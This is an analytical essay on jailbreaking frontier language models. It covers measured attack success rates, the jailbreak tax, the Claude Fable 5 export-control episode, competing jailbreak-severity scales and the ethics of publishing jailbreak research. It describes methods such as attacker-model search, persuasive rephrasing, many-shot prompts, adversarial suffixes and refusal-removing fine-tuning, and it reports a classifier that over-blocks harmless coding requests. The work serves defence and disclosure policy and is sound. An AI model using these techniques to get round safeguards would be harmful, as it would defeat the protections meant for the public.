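Franco's study includes the adaptive attacks that FAR.AI left out. It used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and counted an attempt as a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer as harmful. It ran two of the attack families in full on all three Anthropic models. In one, an attacker model searches through many versions of a prompt and pursues the promising ones. In the other, the attacker model rephrases the request persuasively just once, without seeing any reply.

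| Model | Search | One-shot persuasion | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.5% | 3.0% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 5.0% | 0.4% | 2.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.8% | 7.6% | 8.2% |

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 in its test, but the model still gave harmful answers to one request in twenty under search. These results are consistent because Franco counted single requests, including many on subjects that developers guard less closely than weapons, while a universal jailbreak has to work on most requests in a field.

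The newest of the three models, Fable 5.1, did worst. A better attacker may be part of the reason, because Franco used a newer open-weight model to attack Fable 5.1. That would fit Panfilov's results. But a better attacker should have helped both one-shot persuasion and search, and between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 persuasion became about eighteen times as effective while search became less than twice as effective. The model's response to persuasion probably changed as well. Whatever the cause, a developer's next release can be easier to jailbreak than its last, even if the developer invests heavily in safeguards.

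Gray Swan's public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers many more models. As of early December 2026, its tests of chemical and biological safeguards covered 54 models and measured the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. That chance was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons on GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% and 3.3% on GPT-6.2 Sol, and 5.7% and 6.2% on Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

An attacker who made 50 independent attempts would break a safeguard with a 1.4% failure rate about half the time, and one with a 5.7% rate about 95% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a request that fails once often keeps failing, and an account that sends 50 such requests may be shut down. Each successful attempt also yields only one answer, and a weapon project needs many. Still, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that these safeguards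 weakened under sustained pressure in Gray Swan's tests.

The company also pays people to break models in public contests. In its November 2026 contest, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model. Only about a quarter of the participants succeeded even once. Success rates ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model from Nvidia. The number of participants who succeeded suggests that jailbreaking current models takes persistence and some skill, but not rare expertise.

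### Whether a jailbroken model keeps its ability

As with fine-tuning, a model that has stopped refusing may still answer poorly. If a jailbreak requires the model to decode a strange format and play a character while answering a hard question, the model has less capacity left for the question.

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy models lose when jailbroken. Like Dombrowski and colleagues, they used harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, but they first made the models refuse to answer them. They then used eight jailbreaks to get past these refusals and compared the answers with the original model's. All the jailbreaks got models to answer, but accuracy in mathematics fell by as much as 92%. The loss varied greatly between jailbreaks, even those that defeated refusals equally often, and larger models did not reliably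 lose less.

Some published success rates overstate the danger. Panfilov and Franco both used judge models to decide whether an answer was harmful, and a judge can mistake a confident, wrong answer for a dangerous one. Franco's panel threw out between about a sixteenth and five-sixths of the apparent successes, depending on the model and the attack, which shows how much a looser standard would have inflated the results. Strict judging removes empty answers, but it cannot fully replace checking whether an answer is correct.

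The loss also varies with the kind of jailbreak. It is probably small for a persuasive request in plain language, which leaves the model free to answer normally. It is larger for complicated disguises, but a stronger model may be able to handle the disguise and still answer well. If so, the loss would shrink as models improve, and the harm from those jailbreaks would grow faster than the models' ability alone suggests. Nikolić's group did not see a clear trend like this, though they tested models from 2024 that are much weaker than today's. The nearest comparison is with fine-tuning, where Dombrowski and colleagues found that removing refusals hurt the answers of larger models less.

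Long tasks reduce an attacker's success further, because the safeguards can intervene at each step. Suppose a task needs ten harmful answers in a row, and a jailbreak works on 75% of requests, FAR.AI's threshold for a universal jailbreak. Without retries, the attacker completes all ten steps only 6% of the time. One retry at each step raises that to 52%, if the attempts are independent. Retries take little effort, but they give the developer more chances to detect the attack. AISI ran its hardest network tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so an attacker who had to keep a jailbreak working for 15 hours would probably do worse than those results.

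### Shared weakness or neglected defence

A jailbreak that works on both an old model and its successor may exploit a weakness that nobody knows how to remove, or one that the developer could fix but hasn't. The difference matters for disclosure because publishing the attack can push a developer to adopt an existing fix, but if there is no fix, it mostly helps attackers until somebody invents a defence.

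DeepSeek V4-Pro is a plain case of neglect. FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that a public jailbreak for the model's predecessor worked on it without any change, and that unskilled attackers got past its safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every field tested. A prompt that still works word for word shows that nobody blocked it. It does not show that blocking it would have been hard. (Since anyone can strip V4-Pro's refusals anyway, the jailbreak gave attackers little.)

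FAR.AI takes the same view of its leaderboard results, saying that every weakness it found has a known defence that another developer already uses. The four models support this. Their developers presumably trained them in the same basic way, so all four should share the weaknesses that *Jailbroken* described, but two of them resisted. AISI made an even cleaner comparison by testing different subjects on a single model. Finding a jailbreak took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. The model's weights and ability were the same in both tests, so the thirtyfold difference must come from the effort the developer had put into biology.

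A defence can hide a weakness without removing it, though. If a classifier blocks a harmful answer, the model behind it may still produce that answer, and an attacker who gets past the classifier can exploit the old weakness again. Running the same family of attacks on each developer's model, with its classifiers on and then off, would settle this. If the attacks succeed against every model with the classifiers off, the models share the weakness and the classifiers are hiding it. Outsiders cannot switch off a closed model's classifiers, so only the developers, or an institute working with them, can run this test.

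It would also help to measure how much work it takes to adapt an old attack to each new release, holding the attacker's skill and tools constant. If the attack works unchanged, that suggests the developer neglected to defend against it. If it fails as written but works after a little rewriting, even though the developer has trained against earlier versions, that suggests a lasting weakness. If attackers have to start afresh, the old family has stopped carrying over. Franco's comparison of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 nearly does this, but it doesn't hold the attacker constant.

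To separate the effect of ability from that of safety work, researchers need models of different sizes with the same safety training. Anil's group could compare sizes within one company's models. Panfilov's group considered giving all its targets the same safety training but decided this would be too expensive and unlike what companies do.

The evidence so far suggests that well-known, fixed techniques carry over mainly because developers neglect to defend against them, while adaptive attacks exploit more lasting weaknesses. When Franco counted only the requests that each model answered, search broke the three Anthropic models at similar rates, between 9.7% and 12.1%, although their resistance to one-shot persuasion differed more than tenfold. AISI's team has also jailbroken every model it tried, including the best defended. Davies expects attacks to become more complex as defences improve,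 and he thinks developers are a long way from solving the problem.

Before deciding what to publish, a researcher who finds a new jailbreak family can run a rough version of this test by trying the jailbreaks on the models that best resist known techniques. If they fail, a defence probably exists that developers of weaker models can copy. If they work, nobody may have a defence ready, and the next generation of models will probably have the same weakness.

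## How jailbreak severity is rated, and against what baseline

Until mid-2026, developers and governments had no common way to tell a trivial jailbreak from a dangerous one. That June, the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious one jailbreak was, and a leading model went offline for 18 days as a result.

### The Claude Fable 5 episode

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending software. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, Anthropic described Fable as similar in capability to Claude Mythos Preview, which it had announced in April and considered too good at finding software flaws for general release. So only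 Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from abilities that Anthropic thought too dangerous to release.

Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past some of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Security teams write such code, known as a proof of concept, to understand a flaw before they fix it, but attackers can also build on it.

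Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) says a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly alarmed the administration, which was also worried about Chinese access to Mythos. On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says the government had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model.

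David Sacks, a presidential adviser who had earlier led the administration's AI policy, defended the order the next day. According to Tom's Hardware, he said the government had warned Anthropic about the jailbreak and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. He said the administration had then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the flaw. Anthropic mentions no such refusal in its timeline, though CNAS also writes that the company did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

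Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter against the order. Nearly 150 security specialists had signed it by 16 June. Fortune (2026) quotes the letter's argument that taking the best capabilities from defenders "without a good reason when our adversaries are rapidly advancing is dangerous". Stamos, who had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, told Axios that Amazon's findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models.

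### Whether weaker models could do the same

Anthropic defended itself mainly by comparing Fable 5 with older and weaker models. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities Fable 5 had found for Amazon, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the proof of concept. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had allowed only routine defensive work. Fable 5's classifiers had blocked that work because Anthropic had set them to refuse many probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

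Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion while its newest models were offline, but outsiders supported much of it. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security and a signatory of Stamos's letter, saw a copy of Amazon's findings and said they involved prompts designed for defensive work, not mass exploitation of the model. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports similar opinions from dozens of practitioners.

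Still, a flaw that Haiku 4.5 can exploit is too easy to show how much the jailbreak would have helped somebody with a harder target. The underlying model was dangerous because it could find flaws that other models miss, so somebody would have to try the jailbreak on such flaws to learn whether it unlocked that ability. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level capability, but it does not describe such a test. Officials had only days to decide, and the comparison did not address the separate worry about Chinese access to Mythos.

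The government approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found them extraordinarily strong. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the fix as one filter tuned to one technique, so the 99% figure does not show how well it blocks other jailbreaks in the same family.

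The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris had warned that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. If Anthropic's defence was right, its customers are having harmless requests blocked to prevent something that much weaker models do anyway.

### Anthropic's draft scale

In July, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, on which it had worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Ratings run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each step is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating depends on four scores:

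- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, such as vulnerability scanners, public collections of exploits and other AI models. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if somebody misuses it. Unreliable output lowers the score, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out what works.
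- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack the technique works for. If it works on only one vulnerability, it scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker who already knows the technique needs to produce a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

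The assessor scores capability gain first. If it is 0, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad or easy the technique is. Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores, and the total sets a minimum level, which the assessor can raise on other grounds.

Anthropic gives a few examples of such grounds. A single output, such as a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, might be alarming enough by itself to need a response. The jailbreak might be much worse when combined with other unfixed weaknesses. Or it might have no near-term fix because it exploits a fundamental capability of the model.

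The rule that a capability gain of 0 means a rating of CJS-0 is essentially the argument Anthropic made in June. By the company's account, weaker models could do the same work as in Amazon's finding, so the gain would be 0 and the finding would rate CJS-0. The rule is sound as far as it goes, because an attacker gains nothing from a jailbreak that unlocks what Haiku 4.5 will do anyway. But it makes the rating depend heavily on one judgement, which the developer is usually the first to make. Although an assessor cannot argue a total down afterwards, nothing stops a developer from scoring the gain at 0 to begin with.

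Adding up the scores can also give odd results. Suppose all four run from 0 to 4, as capability gain does. A jailbreak with a gain of 1 and the maximum on the other three would total 13, while one that produced expert-level attacks (a gain of 4) but was narrow, laborious and secret would total 4. The assessor's freedom to raise a level partly makes up for this.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging component that many Java programs use. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

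Anthropic imagines that someone jailbreaks a model in that month and the model finds the flaw. No other tool or model can find it, so the capability gain is high and the jailbreak is rated severe. If someone jailbreaks a present-day model with the same result, the gain is 0 because the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it. Scoring stops there, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The rating is lower even though the model did the same thing, because the tools available to everyone have improved.

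This is the right baseline for a developer deciding which report to deal with first, because a jailbreak that only repeats what a free scanner finds in seconds is not urgent. Fable 5's classifiers similarly aim to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, and Anthropic treats searches for the rest as low-risk. The line between permitted and blocked searches should therefore shift as other models improve.

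### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In November 2026 it released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares the framework to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which the security industry uses to grade software flaws. According to Kumari, in *Explained*, the Forum plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks and is taking comments until 21 December. The Forum advises against relying on the framework for now.

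The Forum also uses four scores, each from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope measure how serious the jailbreak is. Ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure how likely somebody is to find and use it. Together they give a rating from low to critical. Tom's Hardware calls the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, though it could not confirm that Anthropic had influenced the Forum's version. Both frameworks cover only hacking, not biological or chemical weapons. In both, the baseline moves with the available tools, so a capability gain of 0 in 2028 will mean something different from a 0 in 2026.

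The Forum's framework gives capability gain a larger role than Anthropic's draft, which adds any gain above 0 to three other scores. In the Forum's framework, the gain sets both a minimum and a maximum for the other scores, which presumably prevents a jailbreak with a small gain from being rated critical just because it is easy to use.

The Forum also stresses that a jailbreak rated 0 can still cause harm, and that the rating means only that the developer should handle it through its ordinary policies. For example, if a jailbroken model helps somebody flood a website with traffic until it goes down, the gain is 0 unless the model produces a better attack than the ones criminals already sell.

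The top scores for capability gain also differ. Anthropic's 4 depends on how good the output is compared with an expert's. The Forum's 3 is for a jailbreak that gives the attacker roughly what the same model could do without safeguards, which is closer to a measure of how completely the safeguards failed. A jailbreak that completely defeats the safeguards of one model and later those of a far more capable successor scores 3 both times, although the attacker can do much more with the successor. Anthropic's scale has a similar limit at a higher level of capability, since a jailbreak would score 4 whether the model equals an expert or greatly surpasses experts.

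CNAS wants the government to rate jailbreaks by universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Depth is whether a jailbreak works for a single reply, a conversation or a long task that the model carries out with tools. Neither Anthropic nor the Forum scores depth separately, but it matters a great deal for network intrusions, which take many steps.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug-bounty programme for AI models, rates a jailbreak by how widely it works and how good the answers are, but leaves out capability gain. The score is a weighted average of the share of vendors affected (weight 0.25), the share of models affected (0.15), the share of harmful subjects the technique can be adapted to (0.3) and the quality of the answers (0.3). In its example, a jailbreak that affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, adapts to 2 of 3 subjects and gives answers of 80% quality scores 0.695, or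 6.95 out of 10.

| Scale | Gain beyond existing tools | Range of harmful tasks | Works on other current models | How easily attackers can get it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Frontier Model Forum | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| CNAS | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 0DIN | No | Yes | Yes | No |

### The same jailbreak on the next model

None of these scales rates how a technique will perform on later models. Anthropic and the Forum score the current gain. The share of affected vendors and models, which 0DIN scores, gives some indication of whether the technique will last, because a jailbreak that works on several companies' models probably exploits something their training methods share.

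In the Log4Shell example, the jailbreak and the model's behaviour stay the same while the tools improve, so the rating can only fall. A rating can also rise if the model improves while the tools stay roughly the same. Suppose a jailbreak works on a model that can do nothing a free model cannot, so it rates CJS-0. Six months later the developer releases a successor that finds flaws no free model can, and the same jailbreak works on it. The gain might now score 3 or 4. Free models will have improved too, but usually not enough to catch up with the frontier.

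Each level is several times more serious than the one below, so even a small chance that a jailbreak will still work on a more capable model matters. If "several" means five, a jailbreak that rates CJS-1 today and would rate CJS-3 on the next model would be 25 times as serious there if it still worked. If the chance of that is only 10%, its expected severity on the next model is 2.5 times its severity today.

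Stopping at zero also discards information that would help with such a forecast. The assessor never rates breadth or ease of weaponization, which depend less on the model's capability than the gain does. A researcher who tested a broad, simple technique on a cheap older model would receive the same CJS-0 as one who found a useless trick.

Anthropic comes closest to considering future harm when it lets assessors raise the severity level of a jailbreak that has no near-term mitigation. This rule seems intended for attacks like many-shot jailbreaking, which exploits an ability that customers want, so an assessor could reasonably rate such a technique above its initial level.

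Anthropic does not say how far an assessor should raise the level under this provision. It also leaves unclear whether a finding that stopped at CJS-0 can be raised at all, though those findings are the most likely to look harmless on a weak model and become dangerous on a strong one. A slow fix only makes it more likely that the technique will still work later, and the draft has no provision for a gain that grows with the model. Neither Tom's Hardware nor Kumari mentions a comparable provision in the Forum's framework.

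Developers could fill part of the gap by also rating each reported jailbreak on their next model, which they usually have running internally months before release. Outsiders cannot do this, but they can at least date their ratings and repeat them when a new model appears.

### A baseline set by the weakest safeguards

Anthropic rates a jailbreak by comparing it with widely available tools, including weaker AI models. It does not say whether the comparison includes rival models that also need a jailbreak before they will help.

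The choice of baseline makes a large difference because safeguards vary so much between models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that the security of the ecosystem depends greatly on the weakest frontier models people can reach. In FAR.AI's tests, Grok 4.5 was cheap to break, while Fable 5 resisted every attack. If the baseline includes a jailbroken Grok 4.5, a new jailbreak for Fable 5 scores lower than it would if all developers protected their models equally well.

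That is correct from the attacker's point of view, since someone who can get the same help from Grok has little use for a jailbreak of Fable 5. But it also lets every developer point to a more careless one, much as Wallace and colleagues feared when they compared OpenAI's open-weight models with their rivals. The baseline can also shift in the other direction, so that if Grok's developer fixed its safeguards, jailbreaks of Fable 5 would become more serious even though Fable 5 had not changed.

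### Publishing raises the score

Both Anthropic and the Forum score a jailbreak higher if attackers can easily find it. Anthropic gives full marks for discoverability to any jailbreak that is already public. The Forum gives its top score for ease of discovery to a technique that anyone can look up, and 0 to one that needs a great deal of computing, special access or large infrastructure. The highest level on CNAS's diffusion scale is an openly published, working prompt.

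Including discoverability in a severity rating is reasonable for deciding what to fix first, since a jailbreak on a public forum is more urgent than one kept private. It can mislead a researcher who is deciding whether to publish, because the rating is only valid while the jailbreak remains as hard to find as it is now. Suppose a jailbreak scores 3 on each of the first three axes of Anthropic's scale and 0 for discoverability, because the researcher has kept it confidential. The total is 9. If discoverability also runs to 4, publishing would make that rating wrong by raising the total to 13, which may be enough to move the jailbreak up a level.

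Discoverability also combines how hard a technique is to find with whether anyone has revealed it. Anthropic gives 0 to a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, but the highest score to one so easy to find that it is effectively public. A jailbreak can fit both descriptions, in which case the reporter's silence protects hardly anyone because attackers will soon find the technique themselves.

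A researcher could get more use out of these scales by scoring the finding twice, once as if it stays private and once as if it is public. The private score should reflect how hard the technique is to find, whatever the reporter intends to do. Publication would raise discoverability from 0 to the maximum for a jailbreak that takes months of specialist work to find, but would add almost nothing for one that an amateur could find in an afternoon.

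## The case for judging disclosure by current models

Anthropic's and the Forum's scales measure a jailbreak's gain on the models and tools that exist when somebody rates it. Many researchers have judged their own papers in much the same way, by asking how much harm a technique could do with the models people can use now. This standard is the current-model test, and the argument for it runs as follows:

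1. Current models can do little serious harm, even without their safeguards.
2. Defenders need the details of an attack to build a fix.
3. The fix can be ready before dangerous models arrive.
4. So publishing early is safest.

The argument includes the harm disclosure does with today's models and the benefit it brings with future ones. Disclosure is worthwhile on those terms if defenders remove the weakness while models are still harmless. If they fail, attackers will still have the technique when dangerous models arrive, and that harm has to be counted too. The argument therefore depends mostly on its third premise, which its best-known advocates themselves doubted.

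### Two decisions to publish

In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues showed in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that software could produce jailbreaks automatically. Their method searched for strings of characters that, when added to a harmful request, made a model answer it. They developed the strings on open-weight models, and many also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. Until then, people had mostly written jailbreaks by hand, and developers could often block them one at a time.

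Zou's group told the companies that ran the closed models about the attack before publishing the full method and code. They said that the method was easy to implement, that similar ones had appeared before and that any dedicated team would have found it. Because handwritten jailbreaks were already widespread, they thought the added harm was "relatively small for the time being", but they expected the risk to grow as people let models act more independently. In the paper, they also asked whether such attacks should limit where people use language models.

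Anthropic faced a similar decision in April 2024 over the attack that fills a long prompt with invented examples of an AI complying with harmful requests. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the post accompanying the paper by Anil's group, gives four reasons for publishing. The attack had proved hard to fix, and Anthropic wanted other researchers to help. It also hoped to encourage developers to share such findings with one another. The attack was so simple that someone else would probably discover it soon. Current models did not yet pose catastrophic risks, but future ones might, so "now is the time to work to mitigate potential LLM jailbreaks". Before publishing, Anthropic had briefed academics and rival developers in confidence and added some protections to its own systems.

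Anil and colleagues wrote that the benefits of disclosing new jailbreaks "currently outweigh the risk that new jailbreak methods are widely adopted". Few organisations then relied on language models in fields such as defence or healthcare, and the researchers wanted to find the problems before more did.

Only Anthropic's fourth reason depends on current models being weak. The likelihood that others will discover an attack is a reason to publish it regardless of what the models can do, and it needs to be tested separately.

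Alexander Robey, who led a study of jailbroken robots controlled by language models, makes a more general argument. Penn Engineering quotes him as saying that "systems become safer when you find their weaknesses", because developers can then test for and train against them. He goes further in Slashdot's *It's Surprisingly Easy To Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots*, which relays an IEEE Spectrum report, saying that strong defences "can only be designed after first identifying the strongest possible attacks". His group told the robots' manufacturers and leading AI companies before it published.

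Telling the developer first has since become a formal rule in part of the field. In the process described in a 2025 tutorial at the ACL, a major conference on language processing, researchers notify the developer, wait a fixed time (commonly 30 to 90 days) and then release the details. ACL venues have required disclosure since April 2025.

### How much harm an unlocked model could do

The first premise was mostly true when Zou's group and Anthropic relied on it, since anyone with a search engine could have written the letters and articles that Llama 2 produced with its refusals removed. Hacking was already a partial exception in 2024, because Fang's group had built an agent around GPT-4 that could do it.

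For hacking, the premise stopped being true around April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Jailbreaks also can't be relied on to make a model's answers worse. Nikolić's group measured large losses of accuracy in 2024 models, but a 2026 study is titled *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*.

The premise still applies where freely available alternatives provide as much as the attack does. This claim is narrower than the one Zou's group made because it depends on the attack and the date, so a researcher has to check it each time.

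### Which details defenders need

Robey's argument shows that some defenders have to know about an attack, but not that everybody does. The developer of a closed model can act on a private report, and Zou's group, Robey's group and Anthropic all reported privately before they published. Publication then reached the people they had not told, such as academics, smaller developers and companies that build on other people's models.

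Shevlane and Dafoe cite the legal scholar Peter Swire on when this kind of openness helps. Programmers benefit from publishing their code because outsiders find flaws and suggest repairs, whereas an army would learn little from outsiders by publishing a map of its land mines. In 2023, AI developers were more like the programmers, since an academic group could surprise all of them at once. The developers now employ large teams to attack their own models. Shevlane and Dafoe also expected large technology companies to be the defenders most likely to reach an insight on their own. Outsiders may still find what those teams miss, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5, but the largest developers probably need published attacks less than they did in 2023.

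Small developers need published warnings more than large ones do. *No, of Course I Can!* (2025) studies attacks on fine-tuning services that use harmless-looking data. The researchers found that simple defences, applied while the model is answering, stopped most known attacks, and then devised one that was harder to stop. They told OpenAI on 17 January 2025, and OpenAI paid them a reward on 21 February. Both OpenAI and Anthropic gave them permission to publish. They said they wanted to forewarn other providers, but those providers learned of the attack at the same time as anyone who wanted to use it.

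Many published attacks teach defenders very little. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), Rando, who researches language model security, complains that the field has turned jailbreaking into a contest for slightly higher success rates. He asks whether a paper exposes a new weakness or only exploits a known one better. If models already fall for role-play, another fictional scenario teaches defenders nothing new. Neither does a small change that gets an old attack past a patch, since the patch was already known to leave the underlying weakness in place.

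He draws a comparison with the buffer overflow, a software flaw in which a program writes more data to a block of memory than the block can hold. After one famous paper explained how to exploit the flaw, researchers did not write hundreds more papers on the same trick. The later work that mattered introduced either a fundamentally new way of exploiting the flaw or a defence against it.

A group proposing its tenth variation on a role-play attack therefore cannot justify publishing it by saying that defenders need it. Publication may also do little harm if attackers already have nine variations that work. But an attack that breaks a current defence slightly more reliably could help attackers a lot while teaching defenders almost nothing.

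Carlini, one of Zou's co-authors, made a similar distinction in his earlier work on websites. In *Why I attack*, he recalls reporting flaws to the sites' developers and rarely making them public, because nobody else could learn anything from one particular bug. The 2023 paper was different by that standard, since it revealed a weakness that models from several companies shared.

Recent practice varies widely. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how safeguards weaken over long conversations, withholds the exact prompts that worked because they could help attackers "without commensurate research benefit". Its author notified no developers, because the general approaches were already in the literature. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of published attacks, also leaves out harmful prompts and code. It argues that a clear overview of public work mainly helps defenders, since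 attackers could read the several dozen papers themselves.

Some adversaries could work out the most effective combinations of attacks themselves, but most would not bother, and a published list would help them. The survey describes how attacks work without ranking them, so it reveals less than such a list would. It ends with a call for a more uniform norm on disclosure, which the field lacks.

### Why software flaws are the easier case

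The idea that publication helps defenders comes from computer security, and Shevlane and Dafoe examined why publication works there. It helps defenders if it leads more people to look for a solution, a solution exists, and that solution can reach everyone at reasonable cost. Software flaws usually meet all these conditions.

Openness helps defenders less in some other fields. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only full fix was to replace the locks, which couldn't be updated remotely like software. Openness would have helped defenders even less in nuclear engineering. If someone had published the details of uranium enrichment in the 1960s, India and Pakistan would have become better able to destroy each other's cities without being better able to protect their own.

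Shevlane and Dafoe thought many uses of AI were closer to the locks than to the software, because AI can exploit ordinary social habits. Thieves had recently used synthetic speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. People recognise one another by voice, and no patch will change that. Fake-speech detectors would help only if somebody screened the calls, and attackers can train their fakes to evade them. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in "a significant fraction of cases", more often than publishing computer security research would.

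They were writing in 2020 about fake text and speech, and a jailbreak differs from both because it attacks a computer system that somebody runs. Two of their questions, whether a real fix exists and whether it can reach everyone, separate the cases:

| Weakness | Does a complete fix exist? | Can it reach everyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in ordinary software | Usually, within weeks | Mostly, through automatic updates |
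| Jailbreak family on a closed model | Often only a partial block | Yes, for all users of that developer's model |
| Fine-tuning of an open-weight model | No reliable one | No, because copies are out of the developer's hands |

A closed model's developer can change it as easily as a website, but the weakness runs as deep as the one in a master-key lock system. A delay borrowed from software disclosure, such as 30 to 90 days, therefore gives the developer time to block the known examples and perhaps adjust a classifier, but is probably far too short to remove the weakness itself. For an open-weight model, no delay is long enough, and publication can help only with models not yet released.

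Shevlane and Dafoe also qualify the claim that somebody else would have found the attack. It supports publishing if attackers would have found the attack, but not if another researcher would soon have published it, because every researcher can use that excuse, and then everyone publishes. They suggest asking instead "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

Zou's group made the first kind of claim, that any dedicated team intent on misusing models could find its method. Anthropic expected somebody to discover many-shot jailbreaking independently but did not say whether that would be an attacker or a researcher. The Zou group's claim is also weaker than it sounds, because most would-be attackers work alone and with less dedication. Publication gives them a method they would not have found themselves.

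### Whether the fix comes in time

Zou and colleagues thought it "unclear whether such behavior can ever be fully patched", noting that researchers had spent ten years on similar attacks against image-recognition systems without solving them. Anil and colleagues likewise accepted that it might never be possible to fully stop many-shot jailbreaking. Training had only delayed the attack. Surrounding the prompt with warnings nearly stopped it in one test, but they had not yet measured how much the warnings would interfere with ordinary use.

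Anthropic therefore had a promising partial fix before it published, and had found it without outside help. That complicates the argument, because publication makes a difference only if it moves the fix from after a particular date to before it.

Suppose dangerous models will arrive in D months. The fix takes P months if researchers publish the attack and S months if they tell only the developers. Publication prevents harm when P < D < S, because the fix is then ready in time only if the attack is public. If P and S are both shorter than D, the fix is ready in time either way. If both are longer, the fix comes too late either way, and publication has also given attackers the technique.

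If Mythos Preview marks the arrival of dangerous models, D was 24 months for many-shot jailbreaking and a little under three years for the attack by Zou's group. Anthropic's decision to publish would have been justified if a fix needed 30 months of private work but 18 months of public work. If 12 months of private work had been enough, publication would have been unnecessary. Nobody has published an estimate of P or S for either attack, and both differ between developers, because a fix at Anthropic does not protect users of another company's model.

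For a new attack that helps with hacking, D is now zero, so P cannot be less than D, and disclosure can only help by limiting harm already under way. The original argument can still apply to dangerous abilities that models don't yet have, if researchers can identify them.

### Looking back from the end of 2026

Advocates of early publication in effect predicted that defenders would use the time it gave them. Enough time has passed to check that prediction against later models. The table shows how the main published kinds of attack have fared.

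| Published technique | Models that resisted it | Models that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises and stock role-play | Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 | None in the same test |
| Combinations of mostly public techniques | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Misleading examples inside the prompt | GPT-5.2 and OpenAI's "pro" models | GPT-5.4 |
| Automatic attacks built on small open models | No clear case | GPT-5 |
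| Search by an attacker model | None completely | Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 |
| Fine-tuning that removes refusals | No open-weight model reliably | Open-weight models of every generation |

The first row is the clearest success. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), whose totals match Franco's, attacks that persuade the model or adapt to it accounted for 94% of the successful jailbreaks of Opus 4.8 and 97% of those of Fable 5, while the fixed disguises accounted for very few. Anyone who copied a well-known prompt from the 2023 literature would have had almost no success with these models.

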